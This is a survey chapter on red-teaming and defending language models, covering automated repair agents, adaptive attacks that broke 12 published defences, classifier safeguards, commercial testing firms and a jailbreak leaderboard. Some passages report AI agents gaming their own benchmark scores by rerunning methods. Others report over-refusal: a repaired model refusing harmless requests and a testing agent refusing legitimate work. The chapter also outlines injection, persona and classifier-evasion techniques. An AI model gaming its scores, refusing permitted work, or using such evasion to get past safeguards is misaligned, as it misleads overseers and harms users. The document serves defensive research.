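Training on attacks is only one way to repair a model, and AI agents can now search for others. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an early agent of this kind to reduce flattery, political bias and one family of jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues addressed ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception, and their retrained models did better in Petri's simulated conversations.

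For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

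A method that raised a score from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method couldn't succeed by improving the score on only one benchmark.

For each failure, the researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents. For jailbreaks, the agents worked against three kinds of disguise, and the hidden benchmark used a different kind and a different grader. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which again suggests that variety in training matters.

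Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the best agent method was selected from roughly 150 scored ones. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

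In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was optimising for the Petri score, Petri was not an independent check on the result. In the main experiments, Petri was closer to a new attacker because it created a new disguise for each harmful request. But it did not keep learning from the repaired model's replies across many conversations, as a determined attacker would.

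### Twelve published defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested what happens when attackers keep learning. They chose 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, whereas earlier evaluations had generally used stored attacks or a general-purpose search with a small budget.

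The researchers had four methods of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the automated method that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
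|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% on each |
| Training on existing attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 95% for MELON |

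MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on a standard benchmark of attacks on agents, but the evolutionary search, which adapts its attacks, reached 96% in the same setting. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compares the two runs. Keeping this design secret helped only a little, since the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

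People broke every defence in the contest. Together they succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. GPT-Red and Anvil have since outperformed human testers, so a similar study today might rely less on people.

This is strong evidence that a low success rate for old attacks predicts very little about new ones. It is not direct evidence about GPT-5.6, because none of the 12 defences came from self-play on the scale OpenAI describes. The study also aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort breaking it would take. In the tests against detectors, the attacker received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker usually wouldn't see.

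### Making attacks more expensive

Many developers would reply that they never expected to stop every attack. OpenAI concedes in its account of the Atlas attacker that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and aims to keep making it harder to exploit. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so safeguards can interrupt it at several points. The company also used more than 700,000 processor-hours, about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests.

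A second safeguard adds less protection if it fails on the same messages as the first. Suppose an attacker gets the shop's model to name a rival in 5% of messages, and a filter misses 10% of those replies. If the two safeguards fail independently, 0.5% of messages succeed, and the attacker needs about 200 messages per success instead of 20. If the attacker learns to hide the name from the filter in 80% of those replies, 4% of messages succeed, and the attacker needs about 25 per success. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors, although they agree that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers.

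Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented attempt to make attacks harder. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate examples from it, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. Each classifier had access to only half of the exchange, so attackers could split the harmful meaning between the message and the reply.

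*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three successors. The first uses one classifier to read the reply together with the request. The second saves computation by running a lightweight check on every exchange and passing only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. In the third, the lightweight check is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe and the separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and together they stopped more recorded jailbreaks than either did alone.

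Human testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about dangerous weapons. The table shows how many attacks got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
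| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Cheap check, then full classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Internal probe, then full classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The reduction in computing power is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts of serious attacks are so small. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The testers, questions and rewards also changed between some of the trials.

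Attackers who get past the classifiers may still receive poor answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but only 32.3% under one successful type of attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The argument that defences help by making attacks harder to find is strongest when every harmful act requires a new attack, and weaker when one attack can be reused. Experts outside Anthropic's paid testing programme found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions for the third system in the table. Finding them took considerable effort and automated tools, but anyone the experts told could have used them with almost no effort. Anvil's later success against Anthropic's classifiers also suggests that automation is making attacks easier to find.

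### What ordinary users lose

Making a system more robust can also lead it to refuse harmless requests from ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues' system refused 0.38% of real traffic and raised computing costs by 23%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the final system. Both refusal rates include any harmful requests that the classifiers rightly stopped, so the rates of wrongful refusal are lower. The new design accounts for only part of the improvement, because Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old one refused only 0.073%.

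An average over all traffic can also hide frequent refusals for a few people. The internal probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. A biology student could get refusals every week even if most users never got one.

Over-refusal was clearer in a small experiment by Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They started with a version of Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed, and had GPT-6.1 Sol spend 12 hours writing training examples to restore its safety. The table shows results on 337 questions they held back for the final test.

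| | Official model | Refusals removed | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that gave harmful help | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than the official release but refused three times as many harmless requests. Skye and Eam had ruled out any version that raised wrongful refusals by more than five percentage points. The chosen version stayed within this limit on the questions the agent could practise on but exceeded it on the questions held back for testing. A developer who measured usefulness only during training would have missed this.

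Lost ability is harder to detect. OpenAI reports that training against GPT-Red left GPT-5.6's normal capabilities unaffected and did not make it refuse legitimate requests by default, but OpenAI did both the training and the testing. Anthropic says that its automated researchers found fixes without degrading capabilities. But the detailed results from Chen and colleagues show that instruction-following scores fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because it used only 200 instruction-following prompts, too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. The researchers acknowledge that the check could rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

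### A test that could support a control claim

The shop's developer might claim that no attacker who sees only the assistant's replies and sends at most 10,000 messages can find a message that gets it to name a rival more than 1% of the time. The developer might also claim that customers still get equally good answers. To test these claims, the developer would have to freeze the assistant first, because changing it after each discovery would turn the test into more training.

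The attackers should then include some that the assistant did not face in training. One could be the original training attacker, trained further against the finished assistant. Others could be an attacker trained from a different language model and a group of people. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers how the defence works, because a defence that depends on their ignorance may not last.

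Every attacker should get the same budget of messages, computing power and working hours, fixed in advance. They should also attack the old version of the assistant, without the new training. If they can't break that either, their failure against the new version shows only that they are weak attackers. If they break the old version within 50 messages but fail to break the new one in 10,000, the training has made a measurable difference.

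Ordinary customers' questions need a separate test, with enough questions to detect a loss that would matter. The check that Chen and colleagues used had 200 prompts and could miss a drop of about 12 points. Detecting a drop of 3 points would take about 16 times as many prompts, or 3,200, because statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The questions should include some that resemble attacks, such as an innocent request for directions to Northgate Road.

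Outside testers should choose the attacks, check the judge against human labels and be free to publish bad results. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used outside testers for some of their safeguards. Having outsiders train their own attacker against GPT-5.6 and report its success rate at several budgets would add the most to the 0.05% figure.

Passing the test would support the claim only for attackers about as capable as those in the test. Attacking models are improving quickly, so to keep making the claim, a developer would have to repeat the test with each new generation of them, even if the assistant had not changed.

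## Commercial testing of deployed systems and its use to science

The bicycle shop could not run that kind of test itself, but it could hire a firm that specialises in attacking AI systems. Such firms test finished products that academic researchers rarely see from the inside. However, their customers pay to protect a product rather than to find out why models fail.

### What a customer buys

Under the shop's own rules, its assistant must not name a rival, promise a delivery date or offer more than 10% off. No public collection of harmful requests covers these rules, so a testing firm would have to write attacker goals and a judge for each rule. The shop would also want the test repeated whenever it changed the model, its instructions or the stock database, because any change could bring back an old fault or create a new one.

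Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a red-teaming product from their company, Dreadnode. The customer describes what to test in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring programs, then runs the test. The product reports each finding with a severity grade and a link to the prompt and reply behind it. A person can overrule the automated judge, which updates the totals.

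The product also labels each finding with entries from published lists of risks, including one from NIST. A compliance officer may need these labels for a regulator or an auditor. But the software assigns them based on the type of goal and attack, so a label shows which risk was tested, not whether the tested system meets a standard.

After the report, the customer can retrain the model or put a filter around it. The testing firm Gray Swan sells a filter called Cygnal, a small model that checks an agent's inputs and actions against a company's written policies. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said in an interview for Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos* that customers often come to the firm after a released product has misbehaved and they have failed to fix it by rewriting its instructions.

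Fredrikson also explained why a filter need not stop an agent every time it reads a planted instruction. Suppose the shop's agent for ordering parts reads a supplier's page with a hidden command to send out customers' addresses. If the agent ignores the command, it can safely carry on with the order. The filter has to stop the agent only if its next action would send the addresses.

### Two firms that grew out of attack research

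Haize Labs began as an attempt to turn robustness research into a business. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2* in 2024 that many of the team had studied adversarial attacks as undergraduates and planned to do doctorates. They started the company because they saw problems in the AI systems businesses were deploying and thought somebody should test those systems rigorously. Within months they were selling to OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs, and the investment firm General Catalyst had funded them.

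The firm's early research included a faster version of GCG, the gradient search for suffixes. Tang said it was quicker by a few orders of magnitude but still limited, because GCG optimises a list of tokens, while a user can send only text. The target may split that text into different tokens, and the attack can then fail. His colleague Brian Huang had more confidence in attacks that give the model a persona, because developers can easily train a model to resist GCG's suffixes. By then the firm was using many other methods, including tree searches, evolutionary searches and models that work backwards from a desired reply to a prompt that might produce it.

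OpenAI gave Haize Labs about a month to test its reasoning model o1 before release. Haize ran automated attacks aimed at general misuse, such as fraud and misinformation, and checked some of the results by hand because it did not trust automated judges on their own. It could not say publicly which attacks it had used, so outside researchers could not repeat the test on a later model or judge whether the failed attacks had been strong.

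By August 2026 the company was describing itself differently. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs*, a profile based on the company's own material, calls it a builder of AI agents for businesses. Adversarial testing is one part of its service, alongside simulations, supervisor models and filters. The research the profile describes has also moved away from attacks. One project, Verdict, lets developers combine several language-model judges, and another, TournO, is a training method for tasks on which nobody can check the answer directly. eMerge Americas' *Leonard Tang*, a conference speaker profile, also puts reliability first and red teaming second.

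The move makes commercial sense because the shop wants an assistant that gives correct answers, and a list of ways to break it is only a step towards that. The new research may still help red teamers, who also need better judges. But a firm that earns its money by making agents reliable has less reason to study an odd attack that none of its customers will face.

Gray Swan has stayed closer to its origins. Fredrikson and his co-founder Zico Kolter are professors at Carnegie Mellon University who helped develop GCG, and Kolter also co-wrote the 2019 paper on randomised smoothing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists papers going back to 2018. Much of that work was academic research by the founders and their colleagues, so the length of the list is a poor measure of the company's own contribution.

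Gray Swan runs public contests, often sponsored by AI developers, and uses the results to train an automated attacker called Shade. Attacks in turn help train its Cygnal filter. Kolter said in the interview that Shade was now better than people at breaking models. Fredrikson qualified this, saying that Shade found more breaks in a fixed time on a particular set of tasks but was not yet superhuman in general. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, which is a possible conflict of interest when Gray Swan compares different companies' models.

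### Faults in the rest of the product

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. For example, an image-reading model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal but often complied when testers wrote the instructions on top of a picture.

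Some of the faults were in ordinary software, not the model. A video-processing application relied on outdated software, and an attacker could upload a specially made file that made the application's server contact private parts of the network. In another operation, the testers used prompt injections in a less widely used language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that produced a script to run those functions, and used it to extract private data.

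A test that only sent prompts to the model and read its replies would have missed the video fault and probably the chain of steps. Similarly, the shop's assistant might refuse every request to name Northgate Bikes while its connection to the order system lets a stranger read customers' addresses. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the harm that could occur in a particular product and working backwards to how an attacker could cause it.

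The team also looked for harm that can occur without an attacker. Its members posed as someone in distress in conversations with a chatbot. They also repeatedly asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender, and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an attacker deliberately obtains it.

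These case studies are good evidence that such faults exist in real products, but they don't show how common each kind is. The team's preference for simple attacks over gradient-based ones is based on its experience with an unusually large number of products, but it did not compare the two on the same products with equal budgets.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the company's safeguards. Anthropic gave them early versions of its classifiers, the classifiers' scores, models with different levels of protection, and internal documents. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model first, then adapt it to each added safeguard.

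The testers found that content could get past an early classifier if it carried a false note saying a person had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this. The testers also developed an encoding that hid harmful exchanges and worked across many requests. Anthropic judged that blocking only that encoding would leave the underlying weakness in place, so it redesigned the safeguards. This is a useful example of a red-team finding that led to a diagnosis as well as a patch, but the account is Anthropic's own and doesn't include success rates from before and after the redesign.

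### Hundreds of attacks in three hours

Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025, shows how quickly an agent can now produce findings. One operator described what to test, and the agent ran 674 attacks aimed at 68 goals in about three hours. It combined three methods of attack with five ways of handling the prompt, including translating it, framing it as role play and leaving it unchanged. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%.

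The detailed results suggest a lower figure.

| Outcome | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% corresponds to 573 "findings" of any severity. Of these, 421 were of medium severity or higher, the same as the combined number of full and partial jailbreaks. The other 152, graded low, therefore appear to be refusals. If the shop received a report that counted refusals as findings, it might think its assistant had broken a rule when it had refused to.

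The paper also reports success rates of 100% for two of the three attack methods and 96% for the third. These rates cannot be based on the same counting rule as the 85% figure, because no average of them could be that low. They may measure the share of goals reached instead of the share of attacks that succeeded. One model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also served as both attacker and judge.

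The speed is still impressive, but nobody timed human experts on the same goals, so the paper has no direct comparison to support its claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. The researchers acknowledge that a full assessment would take days. In *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people were still better at inventing new chains of exploits and at social engineering that depends heavily on context. He also said that the agent's underlying model sometimes refused to help with a legitimate test because it mistook the operator's goal for a harmful one.

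Even with this much automation, the customer becomes safer only if someone reads the findings, discards the judge's mistakes, decides which findings matter and repairs the real faults. Help Net Security warns that it is easy to mistake a screen showing 232 critical findings for security.

### The cost of finding a reusable jailbreak

A customer choosing between models may care more about how they compare than about the number of faults in each. In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published a ranking, *AI Security Leaderboard*. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

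They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. The collection allows more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer composed another 500. They then screened every combination in three stages:

1. On eight requests in each area, it had to succeed on at least half.
2. On 24 new requests in the area, it again had to succeed on at least half.
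3. On all 72 requests in the area, it had to succeed on at least 75%.

A combination that passes all three stages in at least one area counts as a *universal jailbreak*. Screening saves money and rarely discards an effective combination. For example, one that works on 75% of requests would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
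|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The expert's combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two approaches found the same models and areas to be weak, partly because the expert had to work with the same 67 techniques.

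The automated judge may have made all four models look safer than they are. In a check against 600 hand-labelled replies, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If those rates applied throughout, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests, on average, to be recorded as working on 75%:

(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 0.98.

In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so an attack that worked every time would be expected to score only 67%. Some attacks must be easier for the judge to recognise, because the expert's set included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. Even so, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that its biology safeguards are sound.

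The gap between the two pairs of models is so large that judging errors are unlikely to explain it. xAI also scored low on a separate index from the security company F5 Labs (2026), which in July gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 and Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08. However, F5 Labs tested different versions by a different method, so its scores do not confirm the figures for Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as PAIR and TAP. The ranking therefore shows which models resist combinations of familiar tricks, but not how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would do against the kind of adaptive search that broke the 12 published defences. Timm and colleagues treat the test as a minimum standard that a model can pass without being secure, though failing it shows that the model is poorly protected.

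They also argue that any developer could meet the standard with defences that competitors already use, such as separate filters and monitors that read the model's internal activity. The results for the two stronger models support this and seem to have surprised even people in the field. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, who helped to develop the attacks on KataGo, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse.

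### What researchers gain and lose

Commercial and other field testing gives researchers examples they would struggle to create in a laboratory. An academic team would be unlikely to build a video service with an outdated component just to see whether someone could attack it. Contests also allow comparisons that need hundreds of participants and prize money. In one Gray Swan contest, skilled testers could choose to trick either an AI agent operating a web browser or a paid human worker doing the same tasks. Fredrikson said that the most skilled testers tricked the human workers 60 to 70% of the time, but tricked a couple of the agents only a handful of times.

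He did not conclude that those agents were safer than people. A person would ignore an email that says the situation is a simulation and asks them to forward all future messages to a stranger, but an agent might still follow it. A ranking from one contest can't capture this difference, but researchers can use the attacks to work out where to look for it.

Another contest on Gray Swan's list of papers, from March 2026, tested whether attackers could also hide an attack from the user. A prompt injection counted as a full success only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. This matters because users often read only the final answer.

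Secrecy is the clearest drawback for research. Haize Labs could not describe its attacks on o1, and Anthropic described the government testers' methods only in outline. There are good reasons to withhold a working attack, but a firm could still publish the number of attempts, the attacker's access and the judge's error rates. These details would help others interpret a result without helping them repeat the attack.

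Customers and sponsors also influence which systems get tested. A developer will pay to test the model it is about to release, but has little reason to pay for tests of ten nearly identical copies that differ only in their training data, even though that experiment would reveal much more about causes. FAR.AI chose its own targets, but it concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and similar weapons, where developers have worked hardest on safeguards. Its results may not apply to other uses, such as enforcing a shop's rules about its rivals.

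Firms that sell tests also benefit from alarming results. Dreadnode's 85% is one example, though the paper also gives the less dramatic figures. A non-profit that wants attention can have a similar incentive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested. The technical report defines the $58 as the cost of an attack that works in at least one area, and it lists no attack on Grok 4.5 that met its standard in biology.

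Pressure to report a pass is harder to document, because a firm that softened its findings to keep a customer would not publish that fact. The pressure could grow if AI security becomes part of insurance and compliance, a possibility Kolter and Fredrikson discuss in their interview. A low failure rate could then be worth money to the company being tested, which could save money by hiring a firm with weak attacks.

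In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed industry exercises and research papers and found little agreement about what red teaming involves. They argue that it can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. They offer a list of questions for organisers to answer to make tests more informative.

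### Disclosure and legal protection

In coordinated disclosure, a common practice in computer security, the person who finds a fault tells the developer first and gives them time to fix it before publishing. FAR.AI largely followed this practice. It sent the companies an unredacted report before publication and removed operational details from the public version. It offers the full version on request to governments, developers and established security researchers.

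Dheekonda confirmed to Help Net Security that Dreadnode did not coordinate with Meta. The paper quoted, word for word, replies containing attack code and instructions for making dangerous substances. Dheekonda said the work was mainly meant to raise awareness and that the techniques were already public. Warning Meta would have helped less than warning the operator of an online service, because Meta cannot repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. But those copies will stay vulnerable, which is also a reason to withhold the replies.

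Practices for disclosing software flaws do not fully suit AI models. Fredrikson pointed out that a programmer who learns of a buffer overflow, a common memory error, knows how to correct it. Nobody has an equally reliable fix for a jailbreak. A developer might block the reported prompt within a day but need months to address the underlying weakness, as Anthropic's redesign suggests. A fixed publication deadline could therefore allow more time than is needed to block the prompt but too little to address the weakness.

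An outsider who tests a product without an invitation also takes a legal risk. Suppose a researcher notices that the shop's assistant reveals customers' orders and sends a few more messages to see how serious the fault is. Those messages might break the terms of service, and the shop could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take such action against testers who act in good faith and follow published rules. The shop's rules might require researchers to use only their own accounts, stop as soon as they see another customer's data and report the fault before publishing it.

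Such a promise would waive only the shop's own claims, not those of the company that supplies its language model or of a customer whose order the researcher had seen. The researcher would also need technical access, because the safeguards on an ordinary Claude account would block most attacks by a program like Anvil. The government testers had both permission and access through their agreements with Anthropic. Independent researchers would need something similar to check Anthropic's strongest claims.

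### Whether researchers should study unrealistic attacks

Some critics think researchers spend too much time on attacks no one would use. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that conference papers on red teaming, as a whole, do not address the right problems. They want researchers to test against clear product rules before abstract principles, to model what real attackers might do, and to study whole systems, including measures such as banning malicious users.

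Testing the whole system can give a very different result from testing the model alone. Suppose each hostile message has a 1% chance of getting the shop's assistant to name a rival. An attacker who can send 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the shop closes an account after five hostile messages, the chance is only 4.9% per account, and the attacker would need about 20 accounts, on average, for one success. A test of the model alone would miss both this protection and its weaknesses, such as how easily the attacker can open new accounts or disguise hostile messages as ordinary ones.

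Evidence about real attackers supports the call for realism. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Apruzzese and others of 100 web pages that might have been designed to evade a phishing detector. The attackers mostly used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Hand-written jailbreaks also circulate on forums much more widely than optimised suffixes.

Clear rules make progress easier to measure as well. A few lines of code can check whether a reply contains "Northgate", but judging whether a reply would help someone make a weapon takes expertise. Choosing the test requests is also difficult. Experts who reviewed a sample of FAR.AI's requests disagreed more about those on chemistry and explosives, because many of these requests could have had a legitimate purpose. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*,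 a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. But if the field studied only what it could measure exactly, it would neglect some of the most serious risks.

The best argument for studying unrealistic attacks is that they can isolate causes. A jailbreak from a forum may combine a persona, a false claim of authority and a required format, while an experimenter can change one thing at a time. Qi and colleagues located the effect of safety training partly by forcing a model to begin its reply with part of a harmful answer, which no customer would do. Ben-Tov and colleagues used GCG suffixes, which no one would type by chance, to trace the route of an attack.

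Kolter says in the Latent Space interview that researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model, return it to an earlier state and run it again with one change, none of which they can do with a human brain. He says adversarial attacks are useful in such experiments because they expose ways the model works differently from a person, which realistic examples alone might not reveal.

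A cause found in this way may still be specific to the artificial attack. For example, a defence against the way GCG suffixes capture attention might not stop hand-written jailbreaks. Commercial testing could help check this. Researchers could use artificial attacks on an open model to look for a cause, then test whether blocking it also stops attacks that succeeded in public contests. If it does, a testing firm could try the same fix in customers' products and let people invent new attacks against it.
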